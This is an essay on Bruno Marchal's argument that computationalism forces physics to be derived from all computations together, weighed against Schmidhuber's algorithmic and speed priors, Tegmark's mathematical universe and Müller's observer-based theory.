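# Bruno Marchal on theories that everything exists: Schmidhuber, Tegmark, Moravec and Egan

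## Marchal's argument and his two points of view

Several authors have proposed that everything exists, though they differ over what "everything" includes: the output of every program, every mathematical structure, or every pattern that someone could find in a cloud of dust. Such a theory does not have to explain why our world exists and others do not. But if every possible course of events is real somewhere, a person who wants to predict what will happen next must work out which of them continue his own experience, and how much weight each one has. The Belgian logician Bruno Marchal centres his work on this problem. He assumes that a computer could take over the functions of a brain, and argues that physicists would then have to derive the laws of nature from all computations taken together, as they appear to a person inside them.

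In his memoir *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal (2023) traces the argument to a question that occupied him at the age of eight, whether an amoeba survives its own division. He defended a thesis on the subject in France in 1998. *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (Marchal, 2004), a paper for the SANE 2004 conference, is the clearest short version in English. He argued over rival theories mostly on the Everything List, a public mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. Marchal published a first version of his argument in 1988. The novelist Greg Egan published *Permutation City* in 1994, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published his paper on a Great Programmer in 1997. In 1998, the cosmologist Max Tegmark published a paper on the mathematical universe, and the roboticist Hans Moravec published an essay on simulation.

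### The three parts of comp

Marchal calls his hypothesis comp, short for computationalism. Its first part, the "yes doctor" hypothesis, is that there is some level of description, called the substitution level, at which a doctor could replace a person's parts with correct digital substitutes and the person would notice no change in experience. Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, retells the idea as a consultation. A doctor offers a patient with terminal brain cancer a computer that runs an artificial network with the patient's own synaptic weights. If the patient refuses, the doctor offers an emulation of every atom in the brain, and then a quantum-mechanical simulation of the particles in the atoms. Anyone who would accept one of these offers is a computationalist. Marchal sets no limit on how fine the level may be, or on how much of the surroundings the copy must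 include; the "brain" could be the whole Milky Way. He also holds that nobody can know their own level, so the doctor has to bet on one.

The second part is Church's thesis. All universal digital machines can compute the same functions on whole numbers, and each can emulate any other exactly, given enough time. The third is arithmetical realism, the assumption that statements about whole numbers are true or false independently of people and of any physical universe. Examples include the statements that there is no largest prime and that a certain program eventually halts. Marchal distinguishes this assumption from the stronger doctrine that only numbers exist.

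Marchal wants to know what follows from comp and does not defend it. In *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)*, a post to the Everything List, Marchal (2000) allowed that a reader who finds the conclusion absurd may treat the argument as a refutation of comp.

### Two diaries and six journeys

Marchal's argument depends on separating what happens to a person from what an onlooker sees, and he uses two diaries to do this. An observer who stays outside the experiment keeps one, and its contents are the third-person view. The traveller keeps the other and carries it into the machine, which destroys and rebuilds it together with its owner. Its contents are the first-person view. These definitions don't commit anyone to a theory of consciousness, and the second half of the 2004 paper replaces them with a formal definition from the logic of provability.

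In the first journey, a machine in Brussels scans the traveller at or below the substitution level and destroys the body. A radio link carries the description to Helsinki, where another machine rebuilds the traveller from local matter. Comp implies that the traveller survives, because the procedure is the doctor's operation done at a distance. The two diaries contain much the same account of the journey.

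In the second, the Helsinki machine stores the description for a year before acting on it, and the two diaries differ for the first time. The observer records the year's wait. The traveller steps out of a windowless booth with no sign that any time has passed, so he writes what he would have written without the delay.

In the third journey, machines in Washington and Moscow both receive the description and rebuild the traveller. To conclude that he survives this duplication, Marchal needs a small extra assumption, which he spelled out in 2000, that the result of a computation does not depend on remote events. If a machine sends someone from the centre of the galaxy to its edge, a star exploding at the opposite edge does not undo the arrival, and neither does a second arrival there. So the traveller survives in both cities, and the observer can write this down in advance. But each copy of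 the traveller's diary will name only one city, and its owner can only hear about his twin in the other, by telephone for instance. The traveller in Brussels therefore cannot predict which city he will see, although nothing in the process is random. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy. He gives each city a probability of 1/2 because the two play interchangeable parts in the set-up.

In the fourth journey, the Moscow machine waits a year while the Washington machine acts at once. Neither copy can detect the delay, so Marchal concludes that the odds are the same as in the symmetrical case.

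In the fifth step, a machine in Brussels scans the traveller without harming him, and a machine in Amsterdam builds a copy. Marchal treats staying in Brussels as destruction followed by reconstitution there with no delay, which makes this another duplication. If the odds were even in the earlier duplication, the person in the Brussels booth has an even chance of finding himself in Amsterdam. Marchal admits that this is counterintuitive, since the machine in Brussels has only taken a very detailed picture. If the traveller goes in certain that he will stay in Brussels, the copy in Amsterdam will know that the prediction failed, but will never convince the one who stayed.

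Marchal notes that this conflicts with a physical reading of Robert Nozick's theory of identity, on which a person continues as whichever later being is most closely continuous with him. On Nozick's view, the Amsterdam copy would be the traveller if the original had died, but is somebody else because the original lives. Survival in one place then depends on events in another, which the assumption about remote events rules out. A follower of Nozick can still accept the doctor's operation, because no original remains. He would reject Marchal's step from independent computations to independent survival, so this journey depends on more than the claim that a digital copy preserves experience.

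In the sixth journey, the receiving machines run the traveller as a program inside simulated surroundings instead of rebuilding him from matter. Comp implies that he cannot tell the difference for some finite time, which grows with the detail of the simulation. Marchal gathers these results into the general invariance lemma, according to which the way to quantify the indeterminacy does not depend on when or where the reconstitutions happen, or on whether they are real or virtual.

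### Running every program

The seventh step replaces the two destinations with infinitely many. It uses the universal dovetailer, a single program that generates every program and runs them all, a few steps of each in turn. It takes turns because some programs never halt. Suppose program A sets x to 1 and then prints x, B has a single instruction that sends the computer back to that same instruction, and C sets x to 2, adds 3 and prints the result. A computer that runs them one after another finishes A, starts B and never reaches C, because B never halts.

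Marchal gives a short proof that no mechanical procedure can, in general, weed out programs like B beforehand. Suppose there were a programming language in which one could write every computable function that yields a value for every number, and nothing else. We could list its programs as P1, P2, P3 and so on, and define g(n) = Pn(n) + 1. Since g always yields a value, some program Pk computes it. Then Pk(k) = Pk(k) + 1, which is impossible. In an ordinary language the same construction causes no contradiction, because the computation of g(k) runs for ever. A perfect filter for endless programs would produce the impossible language, so no such filter exists.

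The dovetailer avoids the obstacle because it doesn't need one program to finish before it starts another. In each round it starts one new program and runs one more step of every program already under way.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | not started | not started |
| 2 | step 2, halts | step 1 | not started |
| 3 | finished | step 2 | step 1 |
| 4 | finished | step 3 | step 2 |
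| 5 | finished | step 4 | step 3, halts |

Program B never stops, but it doesn't delay the others. With an endless list of programs, a fourth would join in round 4 and a fifth in round 5. In general, the j-th step of the i-th program runs in round i + j − 1, so every step of every program runs after a finite time. The complete, infinite run is called UD*.

For now, Marchal supposes a physical universe that lasts long enough and grows large enough to run the dovetailer forever; an eighth step removes the physical computer. By comp, the current state of my brain is a state of some program, so the dovetailer reaches it. It does so infinitely often, because adding any number of idle instructions to a program gives a different program that passes through the same states. Standish concludes that a person cannot tell which program he is, because infinitely many programs produce his history up to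 now and differ afterwards.

Now let the person hold a pen and ask what will happen when he lets go. The ordinary answer is that pens fall. But his present state also occurs all over UD*, and each occurrence is a reconstitution of the kind he met on the six journeys. The next occurrence may come after a wait longer than the age of the universe. By the invariance lemma that makes no difference, and neither does its being virtual. To predict the pen he needs a measure, a rule that assigns weights to all the continuations of his state, including the ones in which the pen turns into a white rabbit. Marchal concludes that physics is that measure. He expects it to apply to infinite histories, since one can list the computations that halt, whereas the endless ones are at least as numerous as the real numbers. (The dovetailer feeds its programs all strings of input bits, first the short ones and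 then longer ones, and so follows every infinite sequence bit by bit.)

Marchal uses this result against the other authors. A theorist may give an entirely correct description, from outside, of a program that computes our universe or a mathematical structure that matches it. But other programs, some with different laws, also reach the state of the person inside, so that person doesn't belong to any single run or universe. If comp is true and the dovetailer runs, then the identity thesis, that one mind corresponds to one body in one universe, is false, because one mind corresponds to infinitely many computations.

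### What "you" refers to

The argument so far depends on the traveller's question in Brussels, "Where will I be?", and critics have objected that the question has no definite sense. After the duplication, two people remember Brussels, and one sees Washington while the other sees Moscow. Everyone knew this in advance, so it is hard to say what anyone was ignorant of. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, illustrate the linguistic problem with a species whose members reproduce by splitting into two identical adults. Such creatures would presumably have a language suited to persons who branch, but in ours "my" becomes ambiguous as soon as someone makes a copy. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) has a fictional doctor state the objection bluntly. A dying patient asks him whether she will really wake up in the simulation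 she has paid for, and he laughs at her for asking a "non-question", since she already knows everything that will be the case in the world.

Marchal replies by dropping the pronoun and looking at the diaries. The traveller writes a prediction before the scan, and each copy checks it against the next entry. "I will see Washington" is false in one diary. "I will see Washington and Moscow" is false in both. "I will see one of the two cities, and I cannot say which" is true in both. This test does not require deciding which copy is the real traveller. The critic can answer that the complete forecast, one copy here and one copy there, was also correct. It was, and it belongs in the observer's diary; the traveller could even copy it into his own. Marchal's reply still succeeds on this point, because the complete forecast would not tell the reader of either diary which city comes next.

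It is less clear that the diaries yield a probability. McQueen and Müller (2026), a philosopher and a physicist, debate this in *Realism about the external world*. They discuss Müller's own theory, in which each momentary state of an observer has a definite chance of leading to another. McQueen asks what these chances are chances of. If a self jumps from the old body into one of the new ones, the other new body is an empty shell, and no test could show which one it is. If a self is only a bundle of connected mental states, there may be no fact about who became whom for the probability to describe. Müller answers that all the copies are equally conscious and that no outsider could ever check which outcome "happened". He takes the probability to be how strongly a person should rationally expect an outcome for himself. He treats "what will happen to me next?" as a basic question and does not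 try to define "me".

Marchal's travellers do not have jumping souls either, so only the second half of McQueen's dilemma applies to his argument. The diaries show that the traveller cannot name the city, but not that he should expect Washington to any particular degree. A physicalist can accept everything in both diaries and still refuse to assign odds.

### Probability as a further premise

Marchal writes that he introduces the 1/2 "just to simplify the presentation" and that the eventual measure might be one of credibility rather than probability. He also writes that the later steps are conditional: if the odds are even with simultaneous arrivals, they are even with unequal delays. He offers some support for the 1/2 from betting and from the frequencies that repeated duplication would produce.

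A good part of the argument follows from comp alone. If comp is true, the traveller survives simple teleportation and cannot detect delays or, for a time, virtual surroundings. Together with the assumption about remote events, comp also implies that he cannot name the city. But it does not give the odds, because the doctor's promise, Church's thesis and the truths of arithmetic do not determine how strongly anyone should expect any outcome. Müller makes the corresponding point about physics. He argues that inferring probabilities from the number of copies means adopting something like the philosopher Adam Elga's principle of indifference, which gives equal weight to all the candidates a person cannot tell apart from himself. Müller calls this a "logically independent addition" to physical theory, and asks what the principle would recommend for infinitely many copies, each slightly less like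 the original than the last. UD* contains infinities of this sort, and equal weights fail there because the total is infinite if each item has the same positive weight and zero if each has weight zero. Standish supplies the missing premise by assuming that what we experience is a random draw from the experiences in the dovetailer's run.

The invariance lemma also contains a premise about probability. Comp implies that the traveller cannot detect a delay, but concluding that his odds must therefore ignore the delay requires a further principle, roughly that differences nobody can notice from inside do not affect probabilities. Marchal himself found a case in which this principle causes trouble. A computer rebuilds the traveller in ten simulated rooms, one showing Washington and nine showing Moscow, and the experiences in the nine Moscow rooms are identical. Counting copies gives Moscow a probability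 of 9/10. If unnoticeable differences do not matter, the nine experiences count as one and Moscow gets 1/2. Marchal then applied the second way of counting to the dovetailer. A brain with n binary inputs has 2ⁿ possible next states, and if duplicates add nothing, all of them are equally likely. The person should then expect white noise at every moment, whatever he is doing, which nobody experiences. Marchal concluded that either comp or this way of counting is false.

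The principle must therefore hold for the timing of copies but fail, or at least change its form, for their number. There may be a good reason to treat the two differently, but it would be a thesis about probability that does not follow from comp. The seventh step is sound as a conditional claim. If there is a right way to weigh one's continuations, and if it ignores when, where and on what machine they occur, then a computationalist in a universe with a dovetailer must get his physics from those weights. Marchal responded to the ten rooms by moving the weights from momentary states to whole computational histories. He told the list that he had never been able to define the weighting by intuition, and that this was one reason he turned to provability logic.

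## Schmidhuber's Great Programmer and the weight of short programs

Marchal's argument ends with a person who needs weights for his possible futures but has no rule for calculating them. In 1997 Schmidhuber proposed a rule that gives more weight to what short programs can produce. He arrived at it by looking for the simplest explanation of a universe, not by thinking about copied travellers.

### Why all universes cost less than one

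Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagines a Great Programmer who wrote a program that runs all possible universes. "Possible" here means computable, so each universe advances in discrete steps, and a finite number of bits describes its state at each step. The computer takes turns running the programs for these universes, as Marchal's dovetailer does. The inhabitants experience only local time and do not know how many instructions the computer executes for each of their moments.

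Schmidhuber judges how simple an explanation is by the length of the shortest program that does the job, and by that measure running every universe can be simpler than running only ours. A program that prints one particular million-digit number with no pattern in it must be about as long as the number, while a program that prints every million-digit number needs only a few lines. The same holds for universes. Almost no history has a program much shorter than itself, because in an alphabet of three symbols there are 3ⁿ histories of length n but fewer than 3ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c. If our universe contains real noise, such as the exact moment of every radioactive decay, a program for our universe alone must list all of it. The Great Programmer's program doesn't have to list any, because every pattern of noise turns up in some run. It also produces the many worlds of quantum mechanics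 without any splitting, since different programs give the same output for a while and then differ.

In *Re: Turing vs math*, Maloney (1999) quotes an objection from Hal, a member of the Everything List. The program that runs everything is itself very short, so if short programs are likely, it should be the most likely universe of all, and it contains every mind in every situation. Schmidhuber (1999) replied in the same discussion that only programs that compute one's own universe "AND NOTHING ELSE" count. The digits of pi may contain every finite history somewhere, but a program that picks one out has to state where it is, which makes the program longer. The short program for everything therefore yields no predictions, and Schmidhuber needs a separate weight for each universe to make them.

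### Weighting by length

Suppose someone types a program at random, choosing each of the three symbols with probability 1/3. He has a chance of (1/3)^|p| of typing a given program p, where |p| is its length. The algorithmic prior of a history s is the sum of these chances over all programs that compute s and halt:

P(s) = Σ (1/3)^|p|

The shortest programs dominate the sum. A program ten symbols shorter than its rival has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times the weight.

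*What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?* (Nelson 2007) gives an example of how this favours a lawful world. One universe follows the standard model of particle physics throughout. Another follows it until 1 November 2007 and then follows different laws. Until that day the inhabitants of both have the same evidence, but the second universe gets less weight because its program is longer: it must also specify the date and the new laws. White rabbits are departures of this kind. There are very many possible departures, so their total weight matters more than the weight of any one. However, first departures at different times exclude one another, so their weights cannot add up to more than 1. The weight of a first departure at the n-th step must therefore shrink towards zero as n grows, while the weight of the lawful program is fixed by its length.

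Hal also pointed out that program length depends on the computer. One can build a computer on which a universe with flying rabbits has a very short program. Schmidhuber replied that this trick works only for a few universes. Any universal computer can simulate any other using a translator of fixed length, so the program length of nearly every universe stays roughly the same from one computer to another. This is a good answer for long histories, but a weaker one for predicting what someone will see in the next second, because the translator may be longer than the difference in length between the programs being compared.

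Standish questioned the preference for short programs. In *Re: Predictions & duplications* (Standish, 2001), he argued that the set of all descriptions contains no information, while the Great Programmer's program contains a few hundred bits, and that the simplest prior gives every description equal weight. Schmidhuber asked how Standish could define "simple" without a method of description. Equal weights would also bring back the original problem that patternless histories vastly outnumber lawful ones, so anyone who chose equal weights would need some other reason to expect order.

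### Weighting by computing time

The algorithmic prior does not depend on how long a program takes, and some short programs take longer than any computable limit. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber suggests that a Great Programmer with limited resources would choose the fastest way of running all universes. This method works in phases, each about twice as long as the one before. Within a phase, each extra bit in a program halves the number of steps it receives. Schmidhuber then postulates that everything the method cannot compute within time t has a total probability inversely proportional to t. The result is the speed prior, which gives about half the weight to a program that needs twice as many steps. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) presented it separately as a tool for prediction. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter,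 2016) showed that a variant can predict sequences from any source whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, although computing the variant takes doubly exponential time.

Schmidhuber uses the speed prior to predict that a short, fast program produces whatever looks random in our world, including the timing of neutron decays and the results of quantum measurements. His reason is that real randomness would need endless new information. Widely separated decays would then follow a common hidden pattern. He reports no evidence for such a pattern and suggests that nobody has looked for one systematically. He also admits that the search could fail even if he is right, since the second billion binary digits of pi look random too. The speed prior also implies that, unless the early states of our universe were unusually hard to compute, the chance that the universe will last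 2ⁿ times as long as it has so far is at most 2⁻ⁿ.

### What it means to be in a universe

In a post of 21 October, *Re: Turing vs math*, Marchal (1999) called his universal dovetailer "equivalent" to the Great Programmer, and the argument from short programs "probably correct and fundamental". But he objected to Schmidhuber's conclusion that you are in the simplest universe compatible with your existence. Under comp, Marchal wrote, "to be in a universe" has no clear meaning, because the dovetailer reaches a person's state in infinitely many runs.

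Marchal put this more strongly fifteen years later. Prince (2015), in *Schmidhuber's time*, asked how a dovetailer could finish simulating one electron experiment with infinitely many branches. Marchal answered that no program generates the multiverse, and that what we call the multiverse is a view of all computations together that the people inside them share. He added that Schmidhuber and Tegmark still rely on an identity thesis that comp rules out.

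This is partly unfair to Schmidhuber, who does take the observer into account. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* he discards the universes that do not contain you and gives each of the others a probability proportional to its prior. He also says that identical observers may live in several universes and have the same experiences until their universes diverge. But his formula counts each universe once, however many copies of you it contains. Suppose you know exactly which universe you are in, that it has a short program, and that someone there is about to duplicate you in Washington and Moscow. The prior only assigns probabilities to universes, so you still do not know what odds to give the two cities. Marchal's objection therefore applies even if a single program computes our universe.

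His 2015 claim goes further than this. Comp allows a program to compute a structure that matches our multiverse in every detail, but it implies that, if the dovetailer runs, that program alone does not determine what the inhabitants will see next. If programs with our laws carried nearly all the weight among those that reach your state, you could still say, to a very good approximation, that you live in a universe with those laws. Marchal would need the measure to rule this out, and in *Re: on formally describable universes and measures* (2001) he told Schmidhuber that he was "a billion miles" from isolating it. He hoped that white rabbits would be extremely numerous and cancel one another, as alternative paths do in quantum mechanics, whereas Schmidhuber's prior makes them rare.

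### A thousand diaries

Repeated duplication shows how much two ways of weighting can differ. Machines copy a traveller to Washington and Moscow, then repeatedly do the same to each copy. After each round, every copy records its city in its diary as W or M. After ten rounds there are 1,024 diaries. One contains only Ws, and 252 contain five of each letter.

Most long diaries have no pattern that would shorten them. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ diaries. A diary that can be compressed by more than k bits has a program shorter than n − k bits, and there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ such programs. So fewer than one diary in 2ᵏ can be compressed that much. For k = 10, that is fewer than one in 1,024, however long the experiment continues.

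If every diary has equal weight, the all-W diary has a share of 2⁻ⁿ, which falls below one in 10³⁰ after a hundred rounds. In the 2000 version of the algorithmic prior, programs consist of bits and need not halt, and a diary's weight is the sum of 2^(−length) over the programs whose output begins with it. Suppose, for illustration, that a program that writes W for ever is 20 bits long. Its output begins with the all-W diary of every length, so this diary always keeps a share of at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Since the share can't rise as n grows and can't fall below this floor, the amount lost in each further round must become negligible. The owner of a long all-W diary should therefore expect another W with a probability close to 1, compared with 1/2 under equal weights.

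Equal weights fit this experiment because the machines give the owner of the all-W diary one successor in each city. If he bets heavily on Washington, one successor wins and the other loses. Marchal (2001) made the point with sixteen rounds and 65,536 Schmidhubers, each wearing his own sequence on a T-shirt. One T-shirt reads WWMWWMWWWWMMMMMM. With W as 0 and M as 1, these are the first sixteen binary digits of pi after the point. This Schmidhuber may think he has found the law of his history, but pi will not help him predict the next round. Marchal called most of the other sequences "not computable". Schmidhuber (2001) pointed out in *Re: on formally describable universes and measures* that this is the wrong term, because a program can always list a finite sequence, even an incompressible one.

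### The exchange of 2011

The argument returned in *Re: first person indeterminacy vs predictability* (2011), an exchange between Marchal and a poster called Digital Physics. The poster held that white rabbits have much shorter programs than random histories do. Marchal answered that very short programs can generate all random structures. The poster objected that such a program generates the whole set, and that the short description of the set "has no predictive power" because predicting one history requires the probability of a program that computes only that history.

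Marchal replied that he had mentioned the set only to illustrate first-person indeterminacy, which he thought Schmidhuber had missed. He said that to keep his position, Schmidhuber had been forced to assume that finite strings are never random. But Schmidhuber wrote in a February 2001 post that a finite past can be random in the sense of being incompressible. Marchal's more substantial answer was that most people will find their histories random under repeated duplication, but not necessarily in the dovetailer's run. He compared this to the difference between a counting algorithm and a universal one.

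We can make that comparison exact. Suppose a computer receives every endless string of input bits, all with equal weight. If the computer only copies its input, every diary of a given length has equal weight, as in the duplication experiment. If it is universal, it treats the input as a program, and once it has read a complete program, the remaining bits make no difference. The inputs that begin with the 20-bit program for endless Ws then make up a 2⁻²⁰ share of all inputs. Equal weights on the inputs therefore give an algorithmic prior on the outputs. Schmidhuber describes the same construction, running all possible inputs and adding up the weights of those that produce a given string.

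So Marchal was right that the two cases differ, but the difference favours the poster's kind of rule. It does not prove the rule, because comp does not require equal weights on the inputs or fix how to count the dovetailer's many visits to one person's state. Still, the poster had identified what a prediction requires, a weight for each history, and Marchal's answer did not supply one.

Marchal and Schmidhuber also disagreed about physics. Marchal expects that if a physicist sends electrons one by one through a device that separates "up" from "down", and labels the results W and M, the sequence will be incompressible. He takes this as a hint that our histories are computable above the substitution level and random below it. Schmidhuber's speed prior implies that a short, fast program generates the same sequence. Finding such a program would be strong evidence for Schmidhuber's view, though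 failing to find one would not refute it.

### Whether computing time can matter

Marchal also told the poster that white rabbits have very "deep" programs. The physicist Charles Bennett defines an object's depth as the number of steps its shortest program takes to produce it. The poster replied that short, fast programs produce white rabbits in video games. Marchal answered that a sustained human hallucination of a white rabbit is different. Perhaps it is, but depth makes an experience rare only if long computations weigh less than short ones. That is hard to reconcile with his own principle that delays do not affect the odds. He could say that a delay is idle time, whereas depth counts necessary steps, but the person inside the computation notices neither the idle time nor the number of steps.

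The same principle conflicts with the speed prior. In February 2001, in a discussion that had begun with Schmidhuber's announcement (2000) of *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Marchal wrote that the distribution over a person's futures "cannot depend, with comp, on arbitrary delays". Suppose that two programs of equal length give a person the same experiences up to now and different ones afterwards, but one takes a thousand times as many steps. The speed prior gives the slower program about a thousandth of the weight. If the person's odds cannot depend on the number of steps, this weighting must be wrong. That conclusion follows from Marchal's principle, but he does not mention the speed prior in that post or in his 2015 answer to Prince.

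Schmidhuber rejected the principle. He wrote that if the probabilities of the possible futures, described from outside, depend on time or place, then the person's own probabilities do too. This is consistent with his 1997 statement that delays go unnoticed, because he held that something unnoticed can still affect the odds. Comp alone does not prove him wrong.

Schmidhuber's reason for counting time, however, depends on the Great Programmer's resources. A person inside the computation does not know how far it will get, and Schmidhuber argues that later phases, which need more computation, are less likely to happen at all. In Marchal's thought experiments, the delayed copy is certain to arrive. A traveller who thought the Moscow machine might break down during its year of waiting would have good reason to favour Washington, even if he accepted everything Marchal says about delays. The speed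 prior can be defended in the same way, as a guess about how much of the dovetailer's program ever runs. But Marchal's final argument concerns UD*, the complete run, in which every step happens, so this reason for preferring fast programs no longer applies. Infinite futures also have probability zero under the speed prior, whereas Marchal expects his measure to apply to infinite histories.

### Müller's prior on observers

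An algorithmic prior that ignores running time does not face this problem, but Schmidhuber's version still assigns weights to universes. Müller (2020), in *Law without law*, assigns weights directly to observers. The paper's single postulate is that universal induction, the method of prediction based on the algorithmic prior, determines the chances of what an observer sees next. The calculation uses only the observer's own state. Roughly, the chance of a next state is the prior weight of the present state followed by that next state, divided by the weight of the present state. Schmidhuber uses the same kind of ratio for the past and future of a whole universe.

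The postulate does not include an external world, but Müller proves that one will seem to exist. If a short program accounts for an observer's long record, most of the weight lies on continuations that fit the same program. The observer will then see what he would see in an outside world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. The result is asymptotic, so it holds more accurately as the record grows and guarantees little for an observer with a short one.

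Müller has developed the theory up to 2026 under the name algorithmic idealism. Two of its conclusions resemble Marchal's. One is that shutting down a simulation does not in general end the lives of the people in it, because their next experiences never depended on that one computer. The other is that nobody should bet on being a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by chance out of disordered matter and soon dissolves, however many of them the universe contains. Müller's theory meets Marchal's demand for weights on a person's own continuations, whatever machine runs them. Müller postulates these weights, whereas Marchal wants to derive them from comp.

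The all-W diary shows an awkward consequence of this postulate. Its owner remembers the machines as well as the Ws, so at first the simplest account of his whole record may be that each trip is like a coin toss. But that account needs one more bit for every round, while "always Washington" needs only a fixed number of bits. After enough rounds, such a prior would lead him to expect Washington with near certainty, although the machines will also produce a copy in Moscow who remembers making the prediction. Müller accepts that an observer's own chances can differ from those outsiders would assign him, and calls such cases "probabilistic zombies".

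Outsiders could not check the prediction, because they would find one copy in each city whichever odds were right. Müller replies that one theory should cover both public and private experiments, and that its success in the public ones is evidence for what it predicts in the private ones. But a physicist who takes simple laws as given expects the same public results. Those results therefore favour Müller's postulate only if the existence of simple laws needs an explanation and his is better than the alternatives.

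## Tegmark's mathematical universe and the observer's place in it

Tegmark holds that every mathematical structure exists and that our universe is one of them. This is a larger collection than Schmidhuber's, which covers whatever programs can compute. In *The Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark (2007) tries to derive his view from an assumption that many physicists already accept.

### From an external reality to a structure

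Tegmark assumes that there is a physical reality completely independent of humans. If so, a complete description of it must make sense to an alien or a future supercomputer that lacks our concepts. It cannot rely on words such as "particle" or "observation", which Tegmark calls baggage. Removing the baggage leaves a set of entities with no properties except their relations to one another, which is Tegmark's definition of a mathematical structure. The smallest interesting example has two elements. We can write its rules as 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, or we can say that two evens make an even, an even and an odd make an odd, and two odds make an even. The labels differ but the relations match exactly, so mathematicians count these as one structure. Tegmark applies the same rule to the world and concludes that if it matches a structure in every relation, it is that structure.

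In *Our Mathematical Universe?*, the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield (2014) accepts the assumption but not the last step. He agrees that reality must have a description free of subjective ingredients, and concludes that the world instantiates a mathematical structure, but not that it is one. A light switch instantiates the two-element structure, because flipping it twice leaves it as it was, but nobody would say that the switch is that structure. Tegmark can reply that the two-element structure leaves out the switch's wires and weight, whereas a complete description of the universe leaves out nothing. Any further property of the universe, he argues, would have no observable effects. That is a reason to ignore such properties, but it doesn't complete the proof, because the rule that matching structures are identical applies to the universe only if the universe is already a structure.

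### Level IV and the computable universe

If existing mathematically and existing physically are the same thing, other mathematical structures are as real as ours. Tegmark calls the collection of all of them the Level IV multiverse. Levels I to III are distant regions of space, regions with different physical constants, and the branches of quantum mechanics, all within one structure. With Level IV, Tegmark answers the physicist John Wheeler's question of why our universe has these equations and not others. Level IV also has a short description, for the same reason that the Great Programmer's program is short. Tegmark estimates that describing our observable universe might take 10¹⁰⁰ bits, while Level I might take a thousand and Level IV would take none.

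Tegmark predicts that physicists will keep finding mathematical regularities and that our universe will turn out to be fairly typical of those that contain observers like us. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2014), reviewing Tegmark's book *Our Mathematical Universe*, finds neither prediction persuasive. He objects that Tegmark can count elegant laws as evidence for a mathematical world and arbitrary laws as evidence of a random selection from Level IV. The second prediction also requires a measure over structures. Aaronson asks what fraction of the multiverse consists of worlds that contain only a single cube. Even with an algorithmic prior, the answer depends on the programming language, on whether a cube needs faces or only edges and corners, and on whether two programs for the same cube count once or twice.

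Tegmark himself worries that some structures may not be well defined. One example is a structure with a relation that holds of a number n if there are two primes larger than n that differ by 2. A program can search for such a pair, but if there is none it will search forever. He therefore proposes a narrower hypothesis, that a program can evaluate every relation in our universe's structure in a finite number of steps. The program only has to specify the relations, not produce history moment by moment. Tegmark thinks the specification might fit on a memory stick and that nobody would need to run it. Each computable structure has a finite description, so one can number them all. The collection as a whole has infinitely many basic relations, so it is not a computable structure, which prevents the paradoxes that arise when a collection contains itself. But nearly all successful physics uses real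 numbers, and most real numbers have infinitely many digits that no finite rule generates, so a program cannot take them as input. Tegmark replies that nobody has measured anything to more than about 15 significant digits, and that the continuum may be an approximation.

On 26 April 2007 Schmidhuber sent Tegmark eighteen numbered comments on the paper, eight of them marked "Serious". His main complaint was that the narrower hypothesis excludes too much, because programs that never halt can also describe a universe. One example is an endless string whose n-th digit is 1 if the n-th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. A computer can begin with all zeros, switch between the programs as it runs them, and change a digit to 1 when its program halts. No digit changes more than once, so any opening stretch of the string is correct after a finite time, though we cannot in general tell when. Schmidhuber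 would allow universes with descriptions of this kind.

He also denied that undecidable questions are a problem for a universe. People can build a computer in ours, and no program can decide in general which programs will halt on it. "So what?", he wrote. One answer to this example, given in Tegmark's published paper, is that our world seems to lack the unlimited memory and time that universal computation needs. But Schmidhuber's point doesn't depend on the example. A program can add and multiply any two whole numbers, yet no program can answer every question about addition and multiplication. So a structure's basic relations can be computable even if no program can settle every question about it.

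### The bird and the frog

Tegmark distinguishes two ways of viewing a mathematical structure. The bird is a mathematician who studies it from outside, and the frog is an observer who lives in it. Because time is part of the structure, the bird sees all of history at once. In a world of Newtonian particles, the bird sees the particles' paths as a tangle of four-dimensional spaghetti. A particle moving at constant velocity is a straight strand, and two particles orbiting each other form a double helix. The frog is a thick bundle of strands that stores and processes information, and it experiences its own length as the passage of time.

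In quantum mechanics the bundle can branch. The bird sees one frog become several by a deterministic law, while each resulting frog sees an event that looks random. This is close to the duplication in Marchal's third journey. Tegmark suspects that quantum branching would confuse us much less if we were computers, used to making and deleting copies of ourselves. In *Mathematical Universe Hypothesis*, Kujawski (2018) asked the Everything List for opinions on Tegmark's idea, and Marchal replied that Tegmark had "missed" first-person indeterminacy. That is unfair as it stands, because Tegmark clearly describes this indeterminacy for copies within one structure. He does not work out the case of copies in different structures.

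Tegmark calls deriving the frog's view from the bird's view one of the most important problems in theoretical physics, because nobody could test a theory of everything without doing so. He claims only to have taken some first steps. His immediate goal is a "consensus view", the part of the picture on which different observers agree. For example, a cat, a bee and a robotic vacuum cleaner perceive a room differently, but they agree on whether the door is open. Tegmark thinks that physicists can derive this shared picture without first understanding consciousness.

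### Marchal's reply

Tegmark announced the paper to the Everything List on 11 April 2007, in *A sequel to my 1996 "ultimate ensemble theory" paper*. A week later Marchal replied that Tegmark was still burying the mind-body problem "under the rug". The frog is one bundle in one structure, so the contrast between frog and bird presupposes the identity thesis. Marchal allowed that such a link between mind and body can make sense. But under comp, one mind has infinitely many computations, so Tegmark would have to justify the link.

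On 30 April Marchal addressed a shorter argument to Tegmark and Schmidhuber. If the physical universe is computable, a computer can emulate us, so comp is true. If comp is true, what we observe depends on infinitely many computations at once, and the result is "not necessarily" computable. He concluded that the hypothesis of a computable universe refutes itself. This does not follow, because what we observe could still be computable even if it need not be.

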